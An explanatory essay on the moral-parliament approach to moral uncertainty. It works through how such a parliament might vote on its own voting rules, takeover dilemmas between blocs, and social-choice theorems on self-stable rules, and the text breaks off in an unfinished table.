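# How a Moral Parliament Would Vote on Changing Itself

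## Moral parliaments and votes on their own rules

A moral parliament is a model for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The agent imagines a parliament where each theory it finds plausible has delegates, with more delegates for theories that seem more probable, and does what the parliament decides. Most writing on the model concerns ordinary decisions, such as what to eat or where to give money. But real parliaments also vote on their own procedures, and a moral parliament could presumably do the same.

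### Not knowing which morality is right

Kira is ordering dinner. She can have pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, or lentil curry, which she would enjoy least. Suppose she knows every relevant fact about the pig and the clams. She may still not know what to order, because she is unsure whose welfare counts. The case comes from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, who give her four views:

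| Moral view | Kira's credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrates count too | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| All animals count | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |

Kira is morally uncertain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) distinguishes this from uncertainty about descriptive matters. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives it, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to one theory, on that theory's own scale.

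Philosophers have three standard answers for her, and each leads to a different dinner. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie, although she thinks it 60 per cent likely that this is wrong. The main objection to this policy is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten varieties, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each variety gets only 9 per cent, so this person would follow egoism. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the policy in 2014 with a strict test for when two theories count as one, but Gustafsson recanted in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The policy can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series, according to every theory the agent takes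 seriously.

Kira could instead pick the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50 per cent. The number of theories no longer matters, but this policy also ignores the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice between an act with a 51 per cent chance of being fine and a 49 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, and an alternative that is at worst slightly wrong. The policy selects the risky act, which looks reckless.

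Maximising expected choiceworthiness accounts for the stakes by averaging each option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighted by credence, and choosing the option with the highest average. We can set aside the pie, since theories with 60 per cent of Kira's credence condemn it, and use invented numbers to compare the other two dishes. Suppose the linguine beats the curry by one unit on both the human-only and vertebrate views, and the ban on pork is neutral between them. Weighted by credence, these theories put the linguine 0.7 units ahead. The all-animals view has a tenth of her credence, so it tips the result to the curry only if it puts the linguine more than seven units below the curry.

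There is no widely accepted method for comparing choiceworthiness across theories in a common unit, and some philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense at all. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that each one's choiceworthiness scores have the same variance over all possible options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious non-arbitrary way to weight them.

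The other big complaint is fanaticism, the tendency of a theory with enormous stakes to dominate the average however improbable it is. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the average for lying is minus infinity. Moreover, almost any act has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, which leaves the averages undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite stakes also undermine expected-value reasoning about ordinary facts, and that a different way of putting Doug's theories on one scale would let him lie. The second reply may well work, but it depends on the comparisons between theories that were already in dispute.

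### The parliament

According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The first public version was a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009). In it, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support across many issues and then vote. An agent with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism would act mostly in its own interest, but might give part of its income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly every other issue to get that. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it literally correct.

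The 2021 report by Newberry and Ord states the idea more formally. They tentatively choose proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. Kira's parliament has 100 delegates, split 40, 30, 10 and 20 among her four views. Sixty delegates want the pie excluded, ten object strongly to the clams, and none object strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win.

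The chamber reaches its result without comparing stakes across theories. A theory's seats depend on credence alone, so a theory on which every question is momentous gets no extra power. Newberry and Ord concede that this has a drawback. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. In straight votes between pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The result can then depend on which pairs are voted on and in what order, so whoever controls the agenda has a good deal of power.

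Yet the model does not specify how to set the agenda. Bostrom acknowledged this in a follow-up comment, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, and also acknowledged that he and Ord had ruled out blackmail among delegates without specifying what that meant. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense to choose the motions. They treat the voting rule as one of many plausible choices, and they leave to later work the questions of when to convene the parliament and when it may repeal a policy.

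Newberry and Ord also take the options and credences as given, as if the parliament "manifests mid-session" whenever a hard choice comes along. Their set-up doesn't include motions to change the parliament itself. Such a motion would also have little point in a variant they discuss, where the parliament sits once and settles a whole life's decisions, because there would be no later sitting for the new rules to govern. They consider this variant impractical and favour separate sittings for separate decisions, which would give today's delegates a reason to care about tomorrow's rules.

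### What a parliament could amend

Self-amendment here means a decision, taken under the current rules, that changes those rules, the seats or the membership. The puzzle is familiar from constitutional law, where Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* examines the legal theorist Alf Ross's worry that a clause authorising its own amendment or repeal leads to paradox. No published work seems to address the question directly for moral parliaments. The closest discussion is two remarks in the forum thread under *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One participant wondered whether delegates could trade promises to modify their own utility functions, with the changes lapsing after the vote. Another mentioned deals to share the risk of losing influence if the agent's credences shift, mainly as an example of a complication best avoided.

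The most obvious thing to amend is the voting rule, which turns ballots into a decision. Newberry and Ord point out that the standard answers to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different voting rules. Following the favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Picking the option most likely to be permissible resembles approval voting, with no deals allowed. Maximising expected choiceworthiness resembles a vote in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. A parliament that changes its voting rule may therefore be changing its whole answer to moral uncertainty. One can also ask which rule should govern that change, which rule should govern the choice of that rule, and so on without end.

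In the model, a theory's seats follow from the agent's credence in it, so a motion to move ten seats from one theory to another is ambiguous. Its supporters could be claiming that the agent's credences are mistaken, which is a question of evidence and argument, or proposing that seats no longer depend on credence. Designers of artificial agents have mostly not had to choose between these. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) assumes that the designer fixes the credences in advance, perhaps after surveying stakeholders, and leaves agents that revise their own credences to future research.

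A parliament could also change its membership by admitting a new theory or expelling an old one. Expulsion goes further than a cut in seats because it leaves a theory with no delegates to bargain or vote for it. If a theory keeps one delegate in a hundred, that delegate can still bargain and, under proportional chances voting, still has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome.

That leaves the bargaining method, the procedure by which delegates reach agreements before a vote or instead of one. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replace voting with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the largest credence-weighted product of gains over what would happen if talks failed. A simpler method is to split resources in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality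 and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The two methods can produce different decisions from the same theories and credences.

### How a delegate ranks rules

Utilitarianism contains no doctrine about two-thirds majorities, but a utilitarian delegate would still care about them because the voting rule affects what the agent ends up doing. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call such preferences over voting rules "induced", meaning that voters rank the rules by the decisions they expect from them.

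Their model is small enough to compute by hand. A society will vote on whether to replace the status quo with some change, and a voting rule is just the number of votes, *s*, that the change needs. A voter does not yet know which side to take, only the probability *p* of favouring the change when the time comes. The voter gets 1 if the preferred side wins and 0 if it loses. The expected value of rule *s* to that voter is then

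*U*(*s*) = *p* × P(at least *s* − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − *p*) × P(at most *s* − 1 others favour it).

In a parliament of three, one delegate expects to favour change nine times in ten, and each of its two colleagues is equally likely to vote either way. This delegate gets its way 92.5 per cent of the time if one vote is enough to pass a change, 75 per cent if two are needed, and 32.5 per cent if all three are needed. For a delegate that expects to favour change one time in ten, the figures are 32.5, 75 and 92.5 per cent. Delegates with these different expectations will therefore disagree about the voting rule, even if neither holds any principle about such rules.

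Barbera and Jackson add that such votes matter only while voters are still unsure what they will want. Under majority rule or anything stricter, if a change has enough supporters to pass, its opponents are too few to raise the number of votes required, and if it doesn't, its supporters are also too few to lower that number. This argument fails for rules that let a minority act, since both sides may then have enough votes to change the rule. Moral delegates know their values from the start, so their uncertainty would have to be about which decisions the agent will face.

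Barbera and Jackson's model differs from a moral parliament in other ways. Its voters decide independently, whereas forty delegates for one theory would presumably vote as a block. Every defeat in the model is also equally bad for a voter, while some defeats are far worse than others by a moral theory's standards. The results are a guide to how delegates might behave, but applying them to moral theories is an inference.

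### Agents that can rewrite their values

A person who decides to stop considering egoism may well be considering it again the next day. Software could make such a decision last, which is why the question is serious for artificial agents.

According to a well-known argument, rational agents would leave their values alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify itself if it takes the effects of modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that wants paintings can foresee that a version of itself that wants poems would produce fewer paintings, so it declines the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the assumptions behind the argument. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function and be able to predict how a modification would alter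 its later behaviour, and the reward function must not itself endorse modification.

A divided agent may not satisfy the first of these assumptions. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences and a fixed common scale, the weighted average is in effect a single utility function, and the argument plausibly holds. An agent that votes or bargains need not have such a function. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that their bargaining approach violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, so its choices can't be explained as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Each delegate can still judge a proposed change by its own theory, but the delegates will often disagree, and the procedure has to decide between them. The last assumption is also doubtful, since a moral theory might well approve of changing one's values in some circumstances.

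### Changes that help everyone and changes that do not

Whether delegates can agree on an amendment depends a lot on whether it leaves any of them worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example with two theories and three options. With the first theory's score listed first, the options are A (1, 0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0, 1). If we add a fourth option, D (0.4, 0.4), choosing it would be a waste, because both theories rank B above it. The Pareto frontier is the set of options where no theory can do better without another doing worse, so it includes A, B and C but not D.

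A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each theory on average, which is better than D and worse than B. If B is removed, D joins the frontier among the non-lottery options, since neither A nor C is better for both theories, but the coin toss is still better than D for both. Newberry and Ord count it in the parliament's favour that it can settle on compromises like D, which maximising expected choiceworthiness would never select. That is less of an advantage if a lottery is available and the theories judge lotteries by their averages.

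Delegates rank rules by expected results, so the same sketch can include rules. Suppose the current rule amounts to a coin toss between A and C, and a proposed rule would reliably lead to B. Each theory's expected score would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, so delegates on both sides have reason to vote for the amendment. Once B is the expected result, however, any further change that helps one theory hurts the other. A motion to let the first theory decide alone would raise its score from 0.7 to 1 and lower the second theory's from 0.7 to 0. Whether that motion passes depends on how many delegates each theory has and how many votes an amendment needs.

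## A proposal to replace the lottery vote with majority rule

Under proportional chances voting, every delegate has some influence on every decision, including whether to abolish this system. A bloc with more than half the seats has a reason to propose majority rule, since it would then win every vote. The lottery gives that proposal a better than even chance of passing.

### How the lottery rewards compromise

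Newberry and Ord divide a vote into three stages. First, the delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, add new options to the ballot, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for a single option. Finally, the lottery picks the winner.

Suppose Kira's 100 delegates skip the negotiation. The 40 human-only delegates vote for the pork pie, the 30 vertebrate delegates for the linguine and the 10 all-animals delegates for the curry. The 20 who reject pork could vote for either of the other dishes. If they choose the curry, the pie has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the other two have 30 per cent each, so 60 delegates face a substantial risk of getting the dish they most want to avoid.

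They can reduce that risk by persuading other delegates to abandon the pie. Each delegate who does so lowers its chance by one percentage point, however everyone else votes. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a vote matters only if it changes which option comes first, so a party with 51 seats could ignore the other 49 delegates. Under the lottery, the same party would lose almost half the time, so it has reason to make concessions even to small groups. Newberry and Ord expect this bargaining to continue until no delegate strongly dreads any option that could still be drawn.

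They predict that Kira's parliament will choose the curry, though they concede that this is not a formal verdict. The prediction seems to depend on there being more than one dinner. Seventy delegates prefer the linguine to the curry, and the 20 who object to pork are neutral between them, so the ten animal-welfare delegates would have to offer something in return for the curry, presumably votes on later motions.

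Majority rule might well change the meal. In head-to-head votes, the linguine beats the curry by 70 to 10. It also beats the pie by at least 50 to 40, unless the animal-welfare delegates prefer the pork pie to the clam linguine. So delegates may propose a new voting rule in order to get the dish they want.

### A motion for majority rule

To illustrate the conflict, suppose the parliament has two blocs, A with 60 seats and B with 40. Each bloc values its own favourite policy at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.8. These numbers represent the value of all the parliament's later decisions, on each bloc's own scale.

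If both blocs vote for their favourites, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B on average. Both blocs prefer the compromise to this, so all 100 delegates vote for it and it is certain to win. Under majority rule, A could pass its favourite and get 1 instead of the 0.8 it gets from the compromise.

Now A moves to adopt majority rule permanently. Its 60 delegates vote in favour and B's 40 vote against, so the motion passes with probability 0.6. If it fails, the delegates return to their compromise. A's expected value is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and B's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

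A also loses little from a failed motion if it can try again. If A tables the motion at every sitting and B only votes against it, the lottery has a 0.4⁵ chance, or about 1 per cent, of surviving five sittings. B could use the same tactic with a motion that lets its own delegates decide everything. That motion has a 0.4 chance of passing at each sitting, so the lottery would have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving five attempts.

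With permanent amendments and unlimited attempts, even a very small party could eventually take complete control of the agent. If a theory with 1 per cent credence has one delegate in a hundred, who proposes its permanent rule at every sitting while nobody else proposes anything, it has about an even chance of succeeding within 69 sittings. The lottery was supposed to prevent this while still giving improbable theories a hearing.

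### The takeover dilemma

B has reason to propose its own takeover instead of waiting for A's motion to pass. If only B proposes one, B's expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, and A's falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If both blocs put their takeovers on the same ballot, one of them must win, so A's expected value is 0.6 and B's is 0.4.

| Expected value to A, then to B | B does not table a takeover | B tables a takeover |
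|---|---|---|
| **A does not table a takeover** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.48, 0.88 |
| **A tables a takeover** | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.6, 0.4 |

A does better by tabling its motion whatever B does. It gets 0.92 instead of 0.8 if B holds back, and 0.6 instead of 0.48 if B doesn't. B also does better by tabling its own, getting 0.88 instead of 0.8 if A holds back and 0.4 instead of 0.32 if A doesn't. But if both table their motions, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, when each would have had 0.8 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both do worse than if neither had. The opening post of *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* asked how delegates should handle such dilemmas but gave no example.

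The result doesn't depend much on the 0.8 figure. As long as the compromise is worth less than 1 to a bloc, that bloc gains by proposing a takeover. Both blocs regret the mutual takeover whenever the compromise is worth more than 0.6 to A and more than 0.4 to B. Under the same conditions, both prefer the compromise to an ordinary lottery between their favourites. So in this two-bloc model, any compromise that the lottery would encourage is vulnerable to the same dilemma, unless the compromise is perfect.

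### What a binding agreement would change

Suppose the delegates can make a binding agreement before anyone proposes a motion. They could promise never to propose a takeover, or promise that all 100 will vote to keep the lottery if somebody does. A would gain 0.2 and B would gain 0.4 compared with the mutual takeover, so both have reason to sign.

A promise alone would be weaker, because once the ballot opens, each A delegate who breaks it adds one percentage point to the chance of a takeover worth an extra 0.2 to A. A lone defector usually changes nothing in an ordinary majority vote. Under the lottery, every vote changes the odds, which encourages compromise on policy but also makes an informal truce about the rules hard to keep.

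At these values, the threat of retaliation would deter B from attempting a takeover, but not A. Suppose A proposes its takeover once and, if that fails, both blocs propose takeovers at the next sitting. A wins the first vote with probability 0.6 and otherwise expects 0.6 from the second, for a total of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. This is more than the 0.8 A expects from the compromise. If B proposes a takeover first and faces the same retaliation, it expects only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Retaliation would protect the compromise only if the compromise were worth more than 0.84 to A.

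The timing of the agreement also matters. If only A has the right to table a motion at the next sitting, A will not sign an agreement that gives it less than 0.92. The blocs could give A that much by randomising between A's favourite and the compromise, with a 60 per cent chance of A's favourite. But that leaves B with 0.32, the same as it would expect from the vote, and no other mixture of the available policies gives B more while still giving A 0.92. B gains from an agreement only if B could also attempt a takeover and can offer not to.

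A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread made a similar point about parliaments that build a successor agent representing only some of their theories. Representatives would benefit from agreeing in advance to oppose such plans, before they know which plans will come up and in what order. A representative that expected the first chance to exclude its opponents might refuse.

Another participant suggested selling votes outright, since a delegate that has sold its vote cannot change its mind later. This could secure a deal on a particular motion. But if the blocs exchanged all their voting rights on amendments, A would receive B's 40 votes and B would receive A's 60, so the threat of a takeover would remain and B would become the more dangerous bloc. The delegates need an agreement about how they will use their votes that holds at every sitting when somebody could propose a permanent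 change.

### When the lottery is a fiction

Newberry and Ord worry that a real lottery could select an option almost everybody rejects. They therefore suggest a variant in which the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The idea comes from Bostrom, who wanted to keep a majority bloc from having absolute power while avoiding the drawbacks of acting at random. Real legislators would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord reply that these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know.

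The fiction works well for ordinary policy. Blocs A and B both fear losing the lottery, so they agree on the compromise. It wins all 100 votes, and no lottery needs to take place.

It works much less well when A proposes majority rule. The delegates think the motion has a 60 per cent chance, but it always passes by 60 votes to 40. B's rival takeover always fails, because it never gets more than 40 votes. If both are on the same ballot, A always wins. B believes that tabling its own motion would raise its expected value from 0.32 to 0.4, but it would get nothing either way.

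A's motion mainly changes what the delegates believe about the procedure, since the option with the most votes was already winning. This new belief removes A's reason to compromise. Before the motion, A settles for 0.8 because it thinks it might lose. Afterwards, it knows it will win, so it takes 1 and leaves B with 0.

Telling the delegates the truth would have the same effect. That creates a problem for any vote on the real rule, because a motion has to identify what it would replace. A motion to replace the lottery would concern a rule that does not exist, while a motion to replace plurality voting would reveal the real rule to the delegates, and A could start voting for its favourite policy before any amendment passed. The agent could change the real rule from outside the parliament, but the parliament would then not be amending itself.

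Ignorance does help B in one case, when the delegates can sign a binding agreement against takeovers. A will sign because 0.8 is more than the 0.6 it thinks it would get from a mutual takeover. It would refuse if it knew that its own motion was certain to pass. The delegates' false belief can therefore protect the compromise, but only if they sign before A's first takeover attempt and nobody discovers how the votes really work.

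The delegates might discover the secret from the voting record. If ten votes split 60 to 40 and the larger side wins all ten, a real lottery would produce that result only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Unanimous votes provide no evidence, since the lottery and plurality voting give the same result. The secret is therefore safest if the delegates always compromise, and votes on disputed amendments are the most likely to expose it.

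Votes with more than two options create another problem. Suppose 35 delegates support a takeover and the other 65 want to protect the existing compromise, but 33 prefer one wording of the protection and 32 prefer another. The 65 believe a lottery will decide the vote, so they expect the takeover to have a 35 per cent chance however they divide their votes, and they see little reason to unite. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the takeover passes. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread suggested limiting votes to two options or using approval voting, where delegates may support several options at once. Either change could prevent this outcome, but neither would stop A's 60 delegates from winning a straight vote.

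### Which rules can survive their own vote?

Some rules might be harder to overturn than the lottery. Economists have asked which rules are self-stable, meaning that no rival can replace them in a vote they govern. Applying their theorems to moral theories is again an inference.

Semih Koray published the basic result in 2000. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) explains that voters rank rules only by what each rule would choose from the options now in front of them. Two rules that choose the same option are tied, and we may break ties in the existing rule's favour. To pass the test, the existing rule must win against every finite set of rivals, whatever the voters' preferences.

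Koray considered rules that always return a single winner, treat options the same whatever their labels, and choose any option that every voter ranks first. The only such rule that passes is dictatorship, where one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Dictatorship passes because the dictator can do no better than a rule that always delivers their favourite, so they vote to keep it.

A society that uses an ordinary voting rule can vote to replace it, even in simple cases. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives an example with five voters and four options. Two voters rank option *x* first, and the other three each have a different favourite but rank *x* last. Plurality voting picks *x*. The Borda rule, which awards points for every position in a voter's ranking, picks option *y*, which everybody ranks first or second. Three of the five voters prefer *y* to *x*, so a plurality vote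 between the two rules selects the Borda rule. With different preferences, a society that uses the Borda rule would replace it with plurality voting in the same way.

A rule can still be stable in a particular dispute. Koray and Slinko construct a case with 19 voters in which plurality voting, the Borda rule, a run-off and a rule based on pairwise majorities each choose a different option. If the society then uses any one of these four rules to choose among the four, that rule wins. A moral parliament could therefore keep its rule for a long time without being a dictatorship. Koray's theorem only implies that some pattern of preferences would overturn a non-dictatorial rule.

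The first of the proof's two main steps matches each option in a set with a rule that would pick it in the present case. Voting on those rules is just like voting on the options. So to avoid being voted out, a rule must pick the same winner when some of the losing options are removed. Otherwise, we could set up a vote among rules in which it would lose.

The second step narrows power down to one voter. Koray and Slinko call a group decisive if it gets its way between two options when everybody else disagrees. Suppose such a group has two parts, and the voters have the following rankings:

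- The first part of the group ranks *a* over *b* over *c*.
- The second part ranks *b* over *c* over *a*.
- Everybody outside the group ranks *c* over *a* over *b*.

The whole group prefers *b* to *c*, so *b* must beat *c*. If *b* also beats *a*, the second part has decided that result alone, since nobody else prefers *b* to *a*. If *a* beats *b* instead, then *a* must also beat *c* for the ranking to be consistent, and only the first part prefers *a* to *c*. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the argument eventually leaves one voter, and further steps show that this voter decides everything.

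These rankings form the same cycle that makes majority decisions depend on the agenda. If three theories with equal credence have these preferences and a rule picks *a*, two of them would prefer a rule that picks *c*. A parliament that decides two-way votes by majority would vote to replace its rule, whichever option that rule had picked.

### Weaker tests

Koray and Slinko reasonably object that Koray's test is too demanding, since it forces a rule to compete with absurd rivals that no society would consider. They introduce a constitution that limits which options an acceptable rule may choose. For example, it might exclude any option that is worse for everybody than some other option.

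The restriction helps surprisingly little. With at least three voters and some technical conditions on the constitution, the only rules that can remain are dictatorships and what Koray and Slinko call antidictatorships. Under an antidictatorship, the outcome is whatever one fixed voter likes least among the options the constitution allows. They point out that when the constitution excludes only options that are worse for everybody, the result depends on all the voters' preferences and gives nobody an unfair advantage. That may be true in a large electorate, but a moral agent using this rule would pick one theory and always take the acceptable option that ranks lowest under it, which is a strange way to respect one's uncertainty.

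Another way to weaken the test is to let a rule face only one rival at a time. Countries usually change their voting systems this way. Switzerland adopted proportional representation in a two-way referendum in 1918, New Zealand replaced its first-past-the-post system in 1993, and the United Kingdom voted to keep its own in 2011. But *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that if a rule treats options the same whatever their labels and survives every two-way vote, it also survives votes with any finite number of rivals. Under Koray's other assumptions, the only such rule is still dictatorship.

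The result is more favourable if we limit which preferences voters can have. A strong Condorcet winner is an option that more than half the voters prefer to each alternative, taken one at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that if such an option always exists, a rule that picks it will survive its own votes. Among rules that respect unanimity and treat all voters and all options equally, it is the only one that does.

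Bloc A holds 60 of the 100 seats, so its favourite is a strong Condorcet winner on every question, which makes majority rule self-stable in this parliament. Under the lottery, A has a 0.6 chance of adopting majority rule at each sitting, and once it does, B can never vote it out. The parliament can return to the lottery only if A's delegates choose to, perhaps because the agent's credences have changed or a new question has divided the bloc.

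### A stability theorem for lotteries

These theorems cover only rules that return a definite winner, so they don't apply directly to proportional chances voting. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera 2025, revised June 2026) extends the question to rules that choose at random.

It's less obvious what it would mean for a random rule to choose itself. Hermida-Rivera treats such a rule as a lottery over non-random rules. For example, random dictatorship draws one voter and adopts that voter's favourite option. With 100 voters, it is the same as a lottery over 100 dictatorships, each with a 1 per cent chance. Suppose the voters use random dictatorship to choose from a ballot containing all 100 dictatorships and any finite number of other non-random rules. No voter can do better than their own dictatorship. If we break ties in favour of each voter's own dictatorship, each dictatorship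 again has a 1 per cent chance, which reproduces the original lottery. Hermida-Rivera calls a rule with this property self-equivalent.

The theorem is that uniform random dictatorship, where every voter has the same chance of being drawn, is the only self-equivalent rule that also meets four democratic conditions:

- Anonymity means that it makes no difference which voter holds which ranking.
- Efficiency means that an option has no chance if every voter prefers some other particular option.
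- Monotonicity means that an option's chance does not fall when it keeps or improves its position against the others in every voter's ranking.
- Neutrality means that the options' labels make no difference.

The proof resembles the earlier one. Self-equivalence, monotonicity and neutrality imply that removing an option with no chance of winning leaves the other options' chances unchanged. Adding efficiency implies that removing options never reduces the chances of those that remain. Hermida-Rivera then shows that an option's chance depends only on which voters rank it first, and is the sum of those voters' contributions. Anonymity makes each voter's contribution equal, so the rule must be random dictatorship.

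At first sight, this is a strong argument for the lottery in a moral parliament. If each delegate votes for its own theory's favourite option, proportional chances voting gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship. Drawing one of 100 delegates also gives every theory a chance equal to its credence. The parliament therefore seems to have picked the only stable democratic rule in Hermida-Rivera's class.

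### Does the theorem cover a moral parliament?

The lottery is supposed to be stable, but A's motion to replace it with majority rule has a 0.6 chance of passing, which already shows that something is missing.

The result depends partly on which options are on the ballot. Hermida-Rivera's test requires every dictatorship to be available, so A's and B's delegates can each vote for their own. This gives A a 60 per cent chance of control and B a 40 per cent chance, the same as the lottery gives them on a single policy. In a two-way vote between majority rule and the lottery, B's delegates can only vote to keep the lottery. Even without any compromise, A would then expect 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, much more than the 0.6 it gets under the lottery, and B would expect 0.16. Control of the agenda therefore matters even for a self-equivalent rule.

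Permanence causes a separate problem. Hermida-Rivera's voters rank rules by what each rule would choose in the current case, and for a single decision it makes no difference whether the parliament draws a dictator or a policy. Over ten decisions, B has about a 0.6 per cent chance of losing all ten if the parliament holds a fresh 60–40 lottery each time, but a 60 per cent chance if it draws one permanent dictator. In the *Polymath-style attack* thread, a participant noticed the same effect when a parliament creates a successor, which makes all the later random outcomes perfectly correlated.

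A delegate that cares only about averages, and sees no connection between the decisions, might be indifferent between ten draws and one. A delegate that strongly values never being shut out completely would prefer ten. Even the first delegate would object to a single draw if repeated draws allowed compromise, because it would be giving up an expected 0.8 for 0.6 or 0.4.

Bargaining is the most fundamental difference between proportional chances voting and random dictatorship. In a footnote, Newberry and Ord concede that the two are mathematically similar, but they reject the name "random dictatorship" because a delegate may have agreed to vote for a compromise instead of its favourite. In the two-bloc example, pure random dictatorship never selects the compromise because neither bloc ranks it first, whereas proportional chances voting always selects it after a successful negotiation.

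This also shows that Hermida-Rivera's efficiency condition is weak. It rules out an option if everybody prefers one particular alternative to it. Random dictatorship can therefore satisfy the condition with a lottery between A's favourite and B's favourite, even though both blocs would prefer the compromise to that lottery.

The theorem still does not apply if we treat negotiation and voting together as one large voting rule. Rules in Hermida-Rivera's framework use only the order in which voters rank the options, but negotiation also depends on how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If the compromise were worth 0.3 to each bloc instead of 0.8, the rankings would be the same, but both blocs would prefer the lottery and would not make a deal.

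The theorem seems to apply to a much simpler parliament, one that makes a single decision, allows no deals and puts every possible dictatorship on the ballot. It doesn't establish whether the lottery would last in a parliament that bargains first and can amend its rules permanently. If the delegates can make binding agreements, all 100 might vote to keep the lottery or adopt a new rule that requires the compromise.

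Hermida-Rivera suggests that the theorem may help explain why most democracies choose their voting rule in two-way contests or by using a different rule. A two-way contest would not protect the lottery, because A would still have its 60 per cent chance of taking over. A different rule for amendments is more promising. The theorems cover only rules that treat all options alike, which excludes any rule that favours the status quo, such as a requirement for two-thirds support, so they don't settle whether a parliament could use the lottery for ordinary decisions and protect it with a stricter rule for amendments.

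## A proposal to change the majority needed, and the rule for amendments

Bloc A could abolish the lottery because its 60 seats gave it a 60 per cent chance of winning any motion, including that one. Suppose the lottery still settles ordinary decisions, but a change to the voting rule needs 67 of the 100 votes. A is seven votes short and B is 27 short, so neither can change the rule alone, however often it tries. But delegates may also want to change the number 67, and Barbera and Jackson's theory covers votes on numbers like this one.

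### How a delegate chooses a quota

In Barbera and Jackson's model, voting rules differ only in their quota, the number of votes *s* that a change needs. A quota is self-stable if fewer than *s* voters prefer any given rival quota. A quota treats the status quo differently from a proposed change, so Koray's theorem about dictatorship doesn't apply.

Voters choose the quota knowing only their probability *p* of favouring a later change. In an earlier version of the paper, Barbera and Jackson suggest that voters can estimate *p* from their own preferences, the present situation and the kinds of change that people might propose. This suits moral delegates fairly well. If the agent gives nothing to charity, a utilitarian delegate can expect to support many changes to its behaviour, while an egoist delegate can expect to oppose most of them.

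To find the best quota, a delegate can consider each possible number of supporters in turn. Suppose exactly three delegates favour a change. If the chance that this delegate is one of them is below one half, the delegate would prefer a rule under which three votes are too few. If it is above one half, three votes should be enough. When delegates decide independently, this chance rises with the number of supporters, so the best quota is the smallest number of supporters at which the delegate is more likely than not to be among them. Quotas get steadily worse as they move away from the best one in either direction, though occasionally there is a tie for best.

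A delegate's preferred quota depends only on how likely they are to favour change compared with the other delegates. Suppose every delegate has a 1 per cent chance of favouring any given change. They all prefer simple majority, even though they rarely favour change, because each is more likely to be on the larger side of any split. Barbera and Jackson prove that when all voters have the same probability *p* of favouring change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota, except that with an even number of voters the quota one vote lower is also self-stable.

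### A parliament of ten

Barbera and Jackson's first example has ten voters, whom we can treat as delegates in a small moral parliament. Each delegate prefers change to the status quo with probability *p*. Four are conservatives (*p* = 0.01) and six are reformers (*p* = 0.99).

If exactly three delegates favour a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has slightly less than a one in two chance of being one of them. With four supporters, the chance is nearly two in three, so reformers prefer a quota of 4. Seven supporters would probably be the six reformers and one conservative, so each conservative has about a one in four chance of being one of them. With eight, the chance is just over one in two, so conservatives prefer a quota of 8.

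Barbera and Jackson's formula for *U*(*s*) gives the following chances that a delegate gets its way:

| Quota | Each conservative | Each reformer | Who can replace this quota |
|---|---|---|---|
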